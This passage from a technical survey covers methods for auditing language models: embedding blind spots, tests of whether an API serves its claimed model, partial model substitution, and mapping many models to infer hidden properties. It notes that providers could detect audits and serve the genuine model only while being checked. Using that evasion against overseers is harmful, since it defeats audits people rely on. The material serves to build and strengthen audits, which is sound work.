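All four embedding models gave similar results on two of the tasks. On the hidden instruction, MiniLM did no better than chance (p = 0.25) and OpenAI's model did only barely better (p = 0.048, which is weak evidence among twelve comparisons). None of the four alternative distance formulas from the same appendix failed in this way. Changing the formula moved balanced accuracy by at most 0.09 within a task, while changing the embedding model moved it by 0.25 on the hidden instruction.

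An instruction to prefer natural approaches may change the slant of an answer without changing its topic. This was also the task where a single question revealed least about a model, so there was less signal to lose. OpenAI's embedding model did worse than nomic's even though it produces twice as many numbers per text, so longer vectors did not help. Elaasar and Lopes also recovered texts most often from OpenAI's embeddings, which suggests that the embeddings preserved the wording but that slant had little effect on the distances between them.

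However, the appendix uses the other embedding models only to sort questions, not to classify the audited models. With enough questions, an auditor using MiniLM might still have found the configurations with the hidden instruction. The result shows that a reasonable embedding model can fail on one task while working on two others, and the auditor could not have predicted the failure from the two successes.

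### What text embeddings tend to miss

Text embeddings can fail to separate a sentence from its negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, negated the first sentence of each pair, and measured whether the original was closer to its negation or to its partner. The negation was closer in about 23% of the pairs rated nearly equivalent and 52% of those rated one step lower. An auditor comparing two models' medical advice in such a representation could easily overlook that one recommends a drug and the other warns against it.

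Embeddings often still contain information about negation, though. Cao improved the results by giving more weight to the coordinates that respond to negation, without retraining any embedding model. *Similarity Is Not Logic*, a 2026 study of models that embed both images and text, found that adding "not" to a phrase shifts its vector in a fairly consistent direction, and traced the failure to how people use the vectors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large gains from fine-tuning on synthetic examples. So a classifier trained on labelled models may detect a negation that has too little effect on plain distance.

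**Numbers.** *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models, including MiniLM and text-embedding-3-small, on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two candidate answers, such as one naming a 20% stake and another naming a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is somewhat stricter than an audit requires, because the embedding has to reflect that 20 is more than 15, while an auditor only needs 20% and 5% to have different embeddings. Even so, an auditor who compares the interest rates that two chatbots quote should extract the figures and compare them directly.

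In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) paired each of 8,327 texts with a copy that had one fact changed, such as beryllium for magnesium, and with a faithful rewrite in different words. A small embedding model placed the false copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, so length probably explains part of this result. But the false copies were still much closer on average even in the quarter of cases where the rewrites expanded the text least. In an audit, a model with one false belief can therefore look identical to its baseline, while a wordier version of the same model looks different.

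Adeola then fine-tuned the embedding model to give facts more weight than wording. This raised the rate at which it chose the faithful rewrite from 0.4% to 29%, but made it worse at recognizing when one sentence follows from another and at matching summaries to their sources. An auditor can therefore change what a map prioritizes, but should expect it to get worse at something else.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) evaluates 40 ways of representing text on tasks where style matters, such as recognizing an author or detecting AI-written text. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the leading general-purpose embedding models, scored 34.7, compared with 41.5 for a simple count of short character and word sequences and 50.8 for the best style embedding. Whether a representation should capture style depends on the audit. An auditor checking whether two services run the same model may want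 it to capture habits of phrasing, while an auditor checking whether a model gives biased advice would rather it ignore them.

How much similarity rises with text length depends on the embedding model. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, the similarity between shortened comments rose with length under BGE but stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 at every length under all-mpnet-base-v2. However, *Pooling and Semantic Shift* found that mpnet's vectors also move closer together when longer texts mix more topics.

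In the comment study, the researchers replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and recomputed their results with DeBERTa, a model not trained to compare sentences. A difference in trend between two political groups kept 81% of its size, so it mostly reflected comment length. An auditor could run the same check by replacing each answer with a random one of similar length, drawn from all the models and questions together. If two models still look far apart after the swap, the distance between them comes mostly from how much they write.

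Embedding models also give more weight to the beginning of a text. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) found that inserting irrelevant text at the start of a document lowered its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than inserting it at the end. A polite opening phrase may therefore affect the distance between two models more than a difference in their final recommendations.

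**Code and other languages.** Elaasar and Lopes recovered short pieces of code much less well than prose. This may be due more to their reconstruction network, which was trained on web passages, than to the embeddings. For code, running the program and comparing its behavior usually works better than comparing embeddings. Languages other than English need a separate check. bge-large-en-v1.5 is an English model, and Cao's results and most of the STEB comparison concern English text, so these results provide little evidence about an audit of answers in Thai.

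### A precedent from image generation

Researchers who build image generators have compared models in a fixed feature space for years, and the history of their standard measure shows how a map can mislead a whole field. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) in 2017, in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*. One passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, and takes the 2,048 activations just before its final layer. With means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$ for the two sets of images,

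$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower score means the generated images are statistically closer to the real ones. The formula uses only means and covariances, so two sets that match on both get a score of zero even if they differ in other ways.

The features were also a problem. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) that FID can be lowered substantially, without making the images look any better, by selecting generated images so that Inception assigns them the same mix of categories as the real ones. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues ran a large experiment in which people rated images from diffusion models as more realistic than FID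 suggested. Stein and colleagues identified reliance on Inception as one cause and recommended features from DINOv2, a network that learns from images without category labels.

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) also found that FID can contradict human raters. In *Rethinking FID*, they replaced FID's features with those from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and its distance with squared MMD, using a Gaussian kernel.

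Inception keeps the features that help it distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, but it was not trained to judge whether a picture looks real. This mismatch did relatively little harm while generators were poor and the differences between them were large. Developers train most sentence-embedding models largely for search and for matching sentences of similar meaning, so an auditor who uses one to look for a covert slant or a missing safety warning faces a similar mismatch. Image researchers discovered the problem because they could show the pictures to people. Auditors can similarly have people read a sample of answers, including some that the embedding model places close together.

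### Do good encoders agree anyway?

The choice of reference representation may not matter for long. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that as networks become more capable, they arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways, because they all learn about the same world. If two good embedding models agree on which answers are close together, an auditor can use either.

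Some evidence supports this. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated vectors from one text-embedding model's space into another's without examples of the same text in both, which would hardly be possible if the two spaces had unrelated shapes. In their audit tasks, Helm and colleagues estimated that one direction separated the audited models, and the estimate was the same with all four embedding models.

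But networks can agree in general shape and still disagree on the details. Huh and colleagues' score for agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remainder is noise or a real difference. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly as an artifact of their size. After they corrected for this, networks still tended to agree on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them, which audits of this kind rely on.

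Comparisons of text embeddings show similar gaps. On numbers such as 0.8, Deng and colleagues measured 74% accuracy for the best model and 51% for MiniLM. Rivera Soto and colleagues found no representation that was best on every kind of style task. Four respectable embedding models also disagreed about the hidden instruction. Good encoders probably agree on topics, so the choice of encoder may matter little for an audit of whether a model learned about politics. But the differences that auditors most need help with tend to be subtler, and auditors can't yet rely on encoders to agree about those.

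### Fixing the map before the audit

An auditor should test a candidate map on examples before using it. The test needs a few dozen pairs of answers that differ only in the audited property, and as many that differ only in length or wording. If the map places the second kind of pair farther apart than the first, the auditor needs another map, or a classifier that learns which directions to weight.

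The auditor should then choose the map, record it and keep it fixed. Someone who tries several embedding models and reports the one with the clearest result will find differences that are not there. The record has to include the model's exact version, the prefix, the scaling of the vectors, the length limit and the method for merging token vectors, because small settings change the vectors and other researchers need them to reproduce a distance. Helm and colleagues, for instance, put the prefix "search_document:" before every answer, as nomic's model requires.

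The reference space is much easier to keep fixed if the embedding model has open weights. A model behind an API can change or disappear. OpenAI, for example, shut down its first generation of embedding models in January 2024. Once a model is gone, nobody can embed new answers in its space, so a baseline stored only as vectors becomes useless. An auditor who keeps the original answers can embed them all again with another model. If the answers are confidential, publishing their embeddings instead is not safe, given how much text Elaasar and Lopes recovered from embeddings.

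The auditor should also check whether the map and the audited model are related. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is related to the Qwen chat models and Llama 3.3 to other Llama models, while OpenAI and Mistral each sell both embedding and chat models. A map trained on much the same data as the audited model may share its blind spots, and a company that controls both could alter the map during an audit. It is unclear how much a shared origin distorts distances in practice. The simplest precaution is to name in advance a second map from an unrelated developer, run the same answers through both, and report any disagreement.

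## Testing whether an API serves the model it claims to serve

Language models sample their answers at random, so an auditor will measure some distance between a service's answers and those of a trusted copy even when the service runs the model it advertises. A two-sample test estimates how often a distance at least this large would arise if the two models were the same.

### How a two-sample test works

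The null hypothesis is that the trusted copy and the API have the same response distribution for every query in the test. The auditor collects answers from both and computes a statistic that grows with the difference between them, such as the estimate of squared MMD. The auditor must then determine which values are ordinary under the null hypothesis.

An auditor who has the weights can simulate this by drawing two samples from the trusted copy, computing the statistic, and repeating the process perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the one from the real comparison.

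Simulation requires many reference answers, but a permutation test uses only the answers already collected. The auditor pools them, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats. If the null hypothesis is true, the API and reference answers come from the same distribution, so the statistic for the real split should be similar to those for the random splits.

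Suppose the auditor asks the trusted copy and the API the same yes-or-no question four times each, and the trusted copy always answers yes while the API always answers no. There are 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the yeses from the noes, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three answers from each, there would be only 20 ways to split them, and the p-value could not fall below 0.10 however different the models were.

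The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a significance level $\alpha$ chosen beforehand, usually 0.05 or 0.01. This level is the false-positive rate, the probability of flagging an honest service. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference. The auditor chooses $\alpha$, but the power depends on the size of the difference, the number of answers, and how well the statistic captures that kind of difference.

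### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues framed the audit of an API as a two-sample problem in 2024 and called it Model Equality Testing. Their statistic is a squared MMD that compares only answers to the same prompt. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ of up to $L$ tokens, the kernel is

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\{y_i=y_i'\},$$

the number of positions at which both have the same token. This is the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ.

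The kernel has one feature for each combination of position and token, so the test compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "buy gold" or "sell silver" with equal probability, and another answers "buy silver" or "sell gold" with equal probability. Each word appears at its position equally often in both models, so the distance is zero, although the models never give the same answer. Changes to real models seldom leave all these frequencies the same.

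The main experiments used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. The researchers collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. They compared five models at full precision with altered versions. Some versions were quantized, with their weights rounded to 16, 8 or 4 bits, and others had a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a provider recognize its own text. At a significance level of $\alpha=0.05$, the median power was 77.4%.

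Detection rates for individual models varied widely around the median. The test always detected 8-bit rounding of Llama-3 70B, but it detected the same change in Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time and in Gemma-2 9B 6% of the time, about as often as it flagged unaltered models. With enough answers, other two-sample tests could reliably detect rounding to 16 bits, but the Hamming test's power rose only slowly as answers were added, so the kernel itself is probably insensitive to much of the change that this rounding causes.

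The test could also detect fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, the test's power was above 50% after a single pass through the data (42 training steps), even when they trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. An auditor may therefore be able to detect fine-tuning without knowing the subject of the new training data.

### Endpoint audits from 2024 to 2026

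Gao and colleagues counted a commercial endpoint as faithful if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's Llama weights, because many providers run Llama at 16-bit precision. They tested the endpoint against each version at $\alpha=0.01$ and rejected this composite null hypothesis only if it differed significantly from both. A faithful endpoint matches at least one version, and the comparison with that version rejects at most 1% of the time, so the combined false-positive rate is also at most 1%. Requiring both comparisons to reject reduces the test's power somewhat.

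The researchers also had to match the chat template, the standard text that software wraps around a user's message. The default template for Llama 3.1 included the current date, but the APIs reported token counts that fit an older template without it. The researchers used the older template for their own copy of the model because the test might otherwise have flagged endpoints for the missing date.

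Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed in the summer of 2024. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider knew of the work before publication. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The audits for the three sets of prompts cost $0.14, $0.83 and $0.93 at the most expensive endpoint, and less than $0.02 in total at the cheapest.

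An endpoint can fail the audit without performing worse than the model it claims to serve. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on a set of coding problems with automatic tests, and found that the distance between two endpoints accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap ($R^2=0.392$). Some pairs were far apart even though both endpoints solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because code can be wrong in many ways.

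These results are two years old and may no longer hold for the same providers. More recent audits have focused on resellers, which pass requests on to another company's model and can save money by substituting a cheaper one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checked 28 endpoints on six such platforms and flagged seven, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven flagged endpoints were advertised as Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the audit flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

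Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, cite a survey in which 45.8% of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check based mostly on a classifier called LLMmap. That share may be too high, because LLMmap wrongly flagged five of 16 endpoints that Fang and colleagues knew to be genuine, although they were testing it against their own method.

Wang and colleagues also audited nine endpoints for open models with three different tests. Gao's test rejected eight, a rank-based test rejected seven, and their own test rejected only two. The providers do not disclose what they run, so outsiders cannot tell which test was right.

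### What counts as the same model

Some of this disagreement comes from hidden system prompts. Wang and colleagues took five open models, left the weights unchanged, and compared each original with versions given one of three system messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Gao's test rejected in 10 of the 15 comparisons, including three of the five where the message was just a space. The rank-based test rejected in eight, and the tool-choice test that Wang and colleagues propose rejected in one.

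Wang and colleagues count all of these rejections as false positives, because the weights were identical. But Gao's test compares response distributions, and by that standard a rejection may be correct. The right standard depends on the claim being audited. A customer who pays for Llama-3 8B probably still gets what they paid for if the provider adds a polite system prompt, but a researcher who measures the model's ability through the same API needs to know about it. Such additions seem common. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% deviated from the official chat template.

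### Later tests and what they require

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compares the API's answers with those of a local copy of the claimed model. As described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the auditor takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the local copy for each prompt. The auditor scores each answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then finds the position of the API's answer when all the answers are ordered by score. If the models are the same, that position is equally likely to be anywhere from 1st to 101st, so the positions should spread out evenly over many prompts. A cluster near either end is evidence that the models differ. Zhu and colleagues report that the test has more statistical power than earlier methods for the same number of queries.

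If the API returns log probabilities, an auditor can detect much smaller changes. In Chauvin and colleagues' method, the auditor repeatedly sends the letter "x" to each side of the comparison, asks for one token in reply, and averages each token's log probability over the requests to that side. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sides' averages, and a permutation test gives the p-value. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five models, many of them only slightly changed. The statistic was higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Gao's test and 50% for chance. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $146 with Gao's test.

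KBF, the method of Fang and colleagues, tests models on obscure numerical facts. The auditor has the genuine model produce facts near the limit of its knowledge and keeps the questions it answers the same way every time, whether or not the answer is right. Consistent errors are useful because other models rarely make the same ones. In one experiment with four models, each repeated its own earlier answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

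The auditor then puts the questions to the reseller and counts the disagreements. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fang and colleagues had 681 questions, and the genuine model's answers disagreed with its earlier ones on 4.3% of them. To be cautious, they use the 99% upper confidence limit of this rate, about 6.4%. If every answer is usable, a reseller fails at $\alpha=0.05$ when its answers disagree on roughly 8% or more of the questions. The two resellers that clearly failed had disagreement rates of 19.7% and 47.9%.

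Among 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions that might save a provider money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It also raised none in 30 comparisons where the genuine model ran with different system prompts, temperatures or supplied documents, while Gao's test raised false alarms in 29 of them. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

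The tool-choice test of Wang and colleagues suits models that act through tools, such as a program that adds calendar entries. Each of 20 tasks offers several tools that would do the job equally well. The auditor runs each task 50 times and records which tool the model picks. The auditor then encodes each choice as a vector with a 1 in the coordinate for that task and tool and a 0 everywhere else. The statistic is the squared distance between the two models' average vectors, which is a squared MMD. To calculate the p-value, the auditor shuffles the choices within each task, since choices from different tasks are not interchangeable. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and never found a difference when comparing a model with itself.

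| Test | What the API must return | What the auditor compares it with | Same fixed feature space for every model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | Yes: one feature per position and token |
| Rank-based test | Text | A local copy with its token probabilities | No: the scores depend on the claimed model |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | Log probabilities from a trusted copy or an earlier date | No: the coordinates are the tokens returned |
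| KBF | Text | Stored answers from the official API | No: each claimed model has its own questions |
| Tool-choice test | The name of the chosen tool | Choices by a trusted copy or the official API | Yes: one feature per task and tool |

None of these tests uses a text-embedding model, which may be sensible. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on four text encoders to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, these classifiers judge one answer at a time, while a two-sample test combines evidence from hundreds. The energy-distance monitor of Leshin and colleagues flagged a change to lower-precision weights at the next check. Token matching and log probabilities are still better first choices for an auditor who suspects quantization.

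### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may send only part of its traffic to a different model, perhaps because the main one is overloaded. Suppose the claimed model has response distribution $P$ for some query, the substitute has $R$, and each request goes to the substitute with probability $\lambda$. The auditor then draws answers from the mixture

$$Q=(1-\lambda)P+\lambda R.$$

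Squared MMD depends only on average features. Write $\mu_P$, $\mu_Q$ and $\mu_R$ for the averages under the three distributions. The average of a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so

$$\mu_Q=(1-\lambda)\mu_P+\lambda\mu_R,\qquad \mu_P-\mu_Q=\lambda(\mu_P-\mu_R).$$

Squaring the length of the second expression gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\lambda^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R).$$

If an API sends a tenth of its traffic to a substitute model and the rest to the claimed one, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its outputs and the claimed model's is a hundredth of what it would be if the substitute handled all the traffic. The same holds for energy distance, which is a squared MMD.

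The tool-choice experiments fit this formula well. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini for all requests, the statistic was $6.7\times10^{-5}$. With no substitution it was $0.75\times10^{-5}$, which is sampling noise. For a substitution rate of 60%, the $\lambda^2$ rule plus this noise predicts $2.9\times10^{-5}$, which matches the measured value. The test detected substitution at 60% but not at 50%. A provider that replaces half of its traffic could still save a good deal of money, although Wang and colleagues argue that having to serve the genuine model so often limits the gain.

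Cai and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gao's test. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, its power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-positive rate.

More answers can make up for the weaker signal. When two models are identical, the random error in the estimate of squared MMD is inversely proportional to the number of answers per question. To detect a substitution rate of 10% as reliably as a complete substitution, the auditor therefore needs about 100 times as many answers to each question. Gao's standard test would need 25,000 answers instead of 250. This would raise the cost of the Wikipedia audit at the most expensive endpoint from $0.14 to about $14, which is affordable for a single audit but not for hourly ones.

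Adding new questions helps less than repeating existing ones, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. In the tool-choice test, increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 60, with five repeats each, raised the share of model pairs it could tell apart only from 66% to 69%. Keeping 20 tasks but increasing the repeats from five to 50 raised the share to 100%.

An auditor can do much better with a question that the substitute always answers in a way the genuine model never does. A single such answer exposes the substitution, and if the substitute handles 10% of requests, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing one within 29 requests. KBF's questions don't separate the models this well, since the genuine model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF reached 95% power at substitution rates of 15%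 to 34% when the substitute was a budget model, and 22% to 55% when it was of the same class as the original.

### Providers that respond to audits

All of these calculations assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognizes an audit could serve the genuine model until the audit ends, and no analysis of the answers would reveal this. Auditors can make audits harder to recognize by sending queries that look like ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based test to avoid detectable query patterns. An auditor using KBF can privately generate new questions when the old ones may have become known. Fang and colleagues found that KBF still worked after a model reworded its questions to sound natural. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks secret.

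With some cooperation from the provider, the auditor can check individual answers instead of comparing distributions. In the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, the provider draws its random numbers from a seed that the auditor knows. The auditor runs the same model with the same seed and should get almost the same text. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The rest can differ through rounding, so the method scores how far each returned token was from winning:

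$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*}).$$

Here $t^*$ is the token the provider returned and $\hat t$ is the one the auditor's copy picks. For each token, $\ell$ is the model's raw score, $g$ is the random noise determined by the seed, and $T$ is the temperature. If the tokens agree, $\delta$ is zero. If they differ only because rounding changed the result of a near-tie, $\delta$ is small. A different model produces larger values more often, and averaging $\delta$ over 300 tokens was enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the claimed weights almost perfectly.

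The fixed seed leaves a provider very little freedom to alter the output. The method needs the weights, so only someone the company trusts with them could run it on a private model. At temperature zero there is no noise term and the seed doesn't matter, so an auditor can already use the method on any endpoint that serves an open model. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would give stronger guarantees, but they are currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

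Hardware attestation is another option. Some recent processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying the exact code and weights loaded there. In a test by Cai and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor, running the model this way reduced throughput by about 15% with one request at a time but by 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service runs. The method works only if the provider opts in and the auditor trusts the chip's manufacturer.

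### Why passing the test does not show that two models are the same

If a test does not reject, the models may be the same, or the test may have too little power to tell them apart. Gao's test would pass an 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B 94% of the time. KBF reports "SAME" when it does not reject, but Fang and colleagues explain that this means only that the audit found too few disagreements.

With enough answers, a test of exact equality will also reject an API over differences that no customer would care about, such as a different type of processor. A provider could then pass a small audit and fail a large one without changing anything.

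An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The auditor first chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest distance that would be acceptable. For a distance $D$ between the two models, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: D\ge\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: D<\varepsilon.$$

The null hypothesis is now that the distance between the models is at least $\varepsilon$, and the auditor has to collect enough evidence to reject it. The auditor computes an upper confidence limit for the distance and declares the models equivalent only if that limit is below $\varepsilon$.

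Suppose the distance is the rate of disagreement on KBF-style questions and the tolerance is 10%. A reseller that disagrees on 1 of 30 questions has a rate of 3.3%, but the 95% upper limit is about 15%, so the auditor cannot declare equivalence. A reseller that disagrees on 30 of 600 has a higher rate, 5%, but it passes because its upper limit is just under 7%. A small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass, unlike an ordinary test, so a provider that wants to pass has a reason to allow more queries.

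The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because almost any service can pass if the tolerance is large enough. One way to set it is to measure how much honest copies of the model differ from one another. Karvonen and colleagues calibrated their method this way by running the same model on different processors and software. For one model, a widely used software library differed from the others by about as much as a deliberate reduction in the precision of the model's working memory. They left that library out of their main comparison but note that it is up to the user to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

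An endpoint could stay within a limit on squared MMD and still solve noticeably fewer problems, because Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between squared MMD and accuracy. An auditor who cares about accuracy should set the tolerance on accuracy itself.

### Private models with no trusted copy

For a resold private model, an auditor can use the developer's own API as the reference. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the official versions, and their test rejected none. But this comparison assumes that the official API serves the model it claims to serve. If the developer served a cheaper model under the same name, the reseller would pass it on and the two APIs would still match.

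An auditor testing a developer's own service can usually compare its answers only with its earlier ones, so a test can show that the service has changed but not which model it runs. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 open and private endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They counted a change only if their statistic was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and they found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models. Of the providers they asked, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details.

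For the open models, an auditor could still compare the new version with the published weights to see whether it was the right model, but a private model has no published weights to compare against. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked, which suggests that those services were stable but doesn't show whether they ran the advertised models.

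## Inferring a hidden property from a map of many models

An auditor who suspects that a private model learned from confidential documents usually has no copy of the model trained without those documents for comparison. The auditor can instead gather other models labelled by whether they have this property, ask them and the private model the same questions, and represent each model as a point on a map, where models with similar answers are close together. If the private model is among the models with the property, it probably has the property too. Helm, Acharyya, Priebe and their co-authors call this map the data kernel perspective space.

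### How to build the map

The auditor sends each of $n$ models the same $m$ queries, repeating each query $r$ times, then embeds the answers and averages each model's $r$ vectors for each query. An $n\times n$ table $D$ records the distance between every pair of models, computed from these mean embeddings.

Classical multidimensional scaling turns this table into coordinates. The auditor squares every distance to get a table $D^{(2)}$, then computes

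$$G=-\tfrac12\,J D^{(2)} J,\qquad J=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

Multiplying by $J$ on both sides subtracts the mean of each row and each column and adds back the overall mean. Each entry of $G$ is then the dot product of two models' positions, measured from the centre of the map. The eigenvectors of $G$ give the directions in which the models spread out, and the eigenvalues measure the spread in each direction. To draw a map with $d$ dimensions, the auditor keeps the $d$ largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ and multiplies the eigenvector of each by the eigenvalue's square root.

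Suppose A and B are two fine-tuned versions of one model, 0.28 apart, and C is another company's model, 0.50 from each of them. Then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.0452&0.0060&-0.0512\\0.0060&0.0452&-0.0512\\-0.0512&-0.0512&0.1024\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 0.1536, 0.0392 and 0. The two positive ones give the coordinates $(-0.16,\,0.14)$ for A, $(-0.16,\,-0.14)$ for B and $(0.32,\,0)$ for C, which reproduce all three distances exactly.

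If the auditor keeps only one dimension, A and B both land at −0.16, because the single axis only separates the unrelated model C from the other two. If A learned from the confidential documents and B did not, no classifier could tell them apart on this map, although the table of distances separated them clearly.

A map of $n$ models never needs more than $n-1$ dimensions, and auditors usually keep far fewer because the small eigenvalues mostly reflect noise. Helm and colleagues (2024) chose the number of dimensions by using a statistical rule to find a sharp drop in the singular values of $D$. According to *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024), the estimated points may converge slowly if auditors keep many dimensions, but may converge quickly to a poor approximation if they keep few.

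The axes have no fixed meaning, because rotating or mirroring the map leaves every distance unchanged. The classifier must therefore assign the same label after any rotation or reflection. Two suitable classifiers are a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest labelled model, and Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the direction that best separates the two groups relative to the spread within them. The audited model's answers help to build the map, but the classifier is trained only on the labelled points. Some methods can add a new model to an existing map without rebuilding it, but they lose a little accuracy.

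### What the theory guarantees

Let $\psi_i$ be the point that model $i$ would have if the auditor knew its exact average answer to every query, and let $\hat\psi_i$ be the point computed from sampled answers. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues prove that the estimated points converge to the true ones, up to a rotation, a reflection or a shift of the whole map, if

$$\frac1r\cdot\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\gamma_{ij}\to0\quad\text{for every model } i,$$

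where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the total variance of model $i$'s embedded answers to query $j$. Averaging $r$ answers leaves a variance of $\gamma_{ij}/r$, so the condition requires the remaining noise per query to vanish. Real models give answers of limited length, which keeps the variance bounded. More repeats are then enough, however fast the numbers of queries and models grow. Strictly, the proof shows convergence only along some sequence of increasing values of $r$.

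The version with a growing number of queries is weaker than it looks because Acharyya and colleagues (2024) divided distances by $m$, the number of queries. When embeddings are bounded, this makes every distance shrink to zero as queries are added. Dividing by $\sqrt m$ instead fixes this without changing the noise condition.

Helm and colleagues extend the result from points to predictions. Write $\mathcal R(\hat{\mathcal T}_n)$ for the expected error of a classifier trained on $n$ estimated points and $\mathcal R(\mathcal T_n)$ for its error when trained on the true points. For any fixed collection,

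$$\mathcal R(\hat{\mathcal T}_n)\to\mathcal R(\mathcal T_n)\quad\text{as } m,r\to\infty .$$

If the classifier's error with the true points approaches $\mathcal R^*_\psi$, the lowest error achievable from those points, as the collection grows, then its error with the estimated points does too. These results require the classifier's output to change smoothly as the points move.

Neither result bounds the gap between $\mathcal R^*_\psi$ and $\mathcal R^*_f$, the lowest error achievable from the models' full behavior. The gap is large if none of the queries is relevant to the property, if the embedding discards the information about it, or if the property changes how much answers vary without changing their average. In those cases, more queries of the same kind, more repeats and more labelled models make the map more precise, but it still lacks the information needed to infer the property. Helm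 and colleagues expect the gap to be hard to estimate in general.

Convergence also doesn't tell an auditor how accurate a map is after a given number of queries. The 2026 paper by Acharyya and colleagues addresses this with a bound on the error. If the noise is small compared with $\lambda_d$, the smallest eigenvalue kept, and the true points fit in $d$ dimensions, then for some rotation $W$

$$\|\hat\psi W-\psi\|\le\frac{K}{\sqrt{\lambda_d}}\left(\frac{C\,n}{\sqrt{mr}}+\frac{\Gamma}{r}\right),$$

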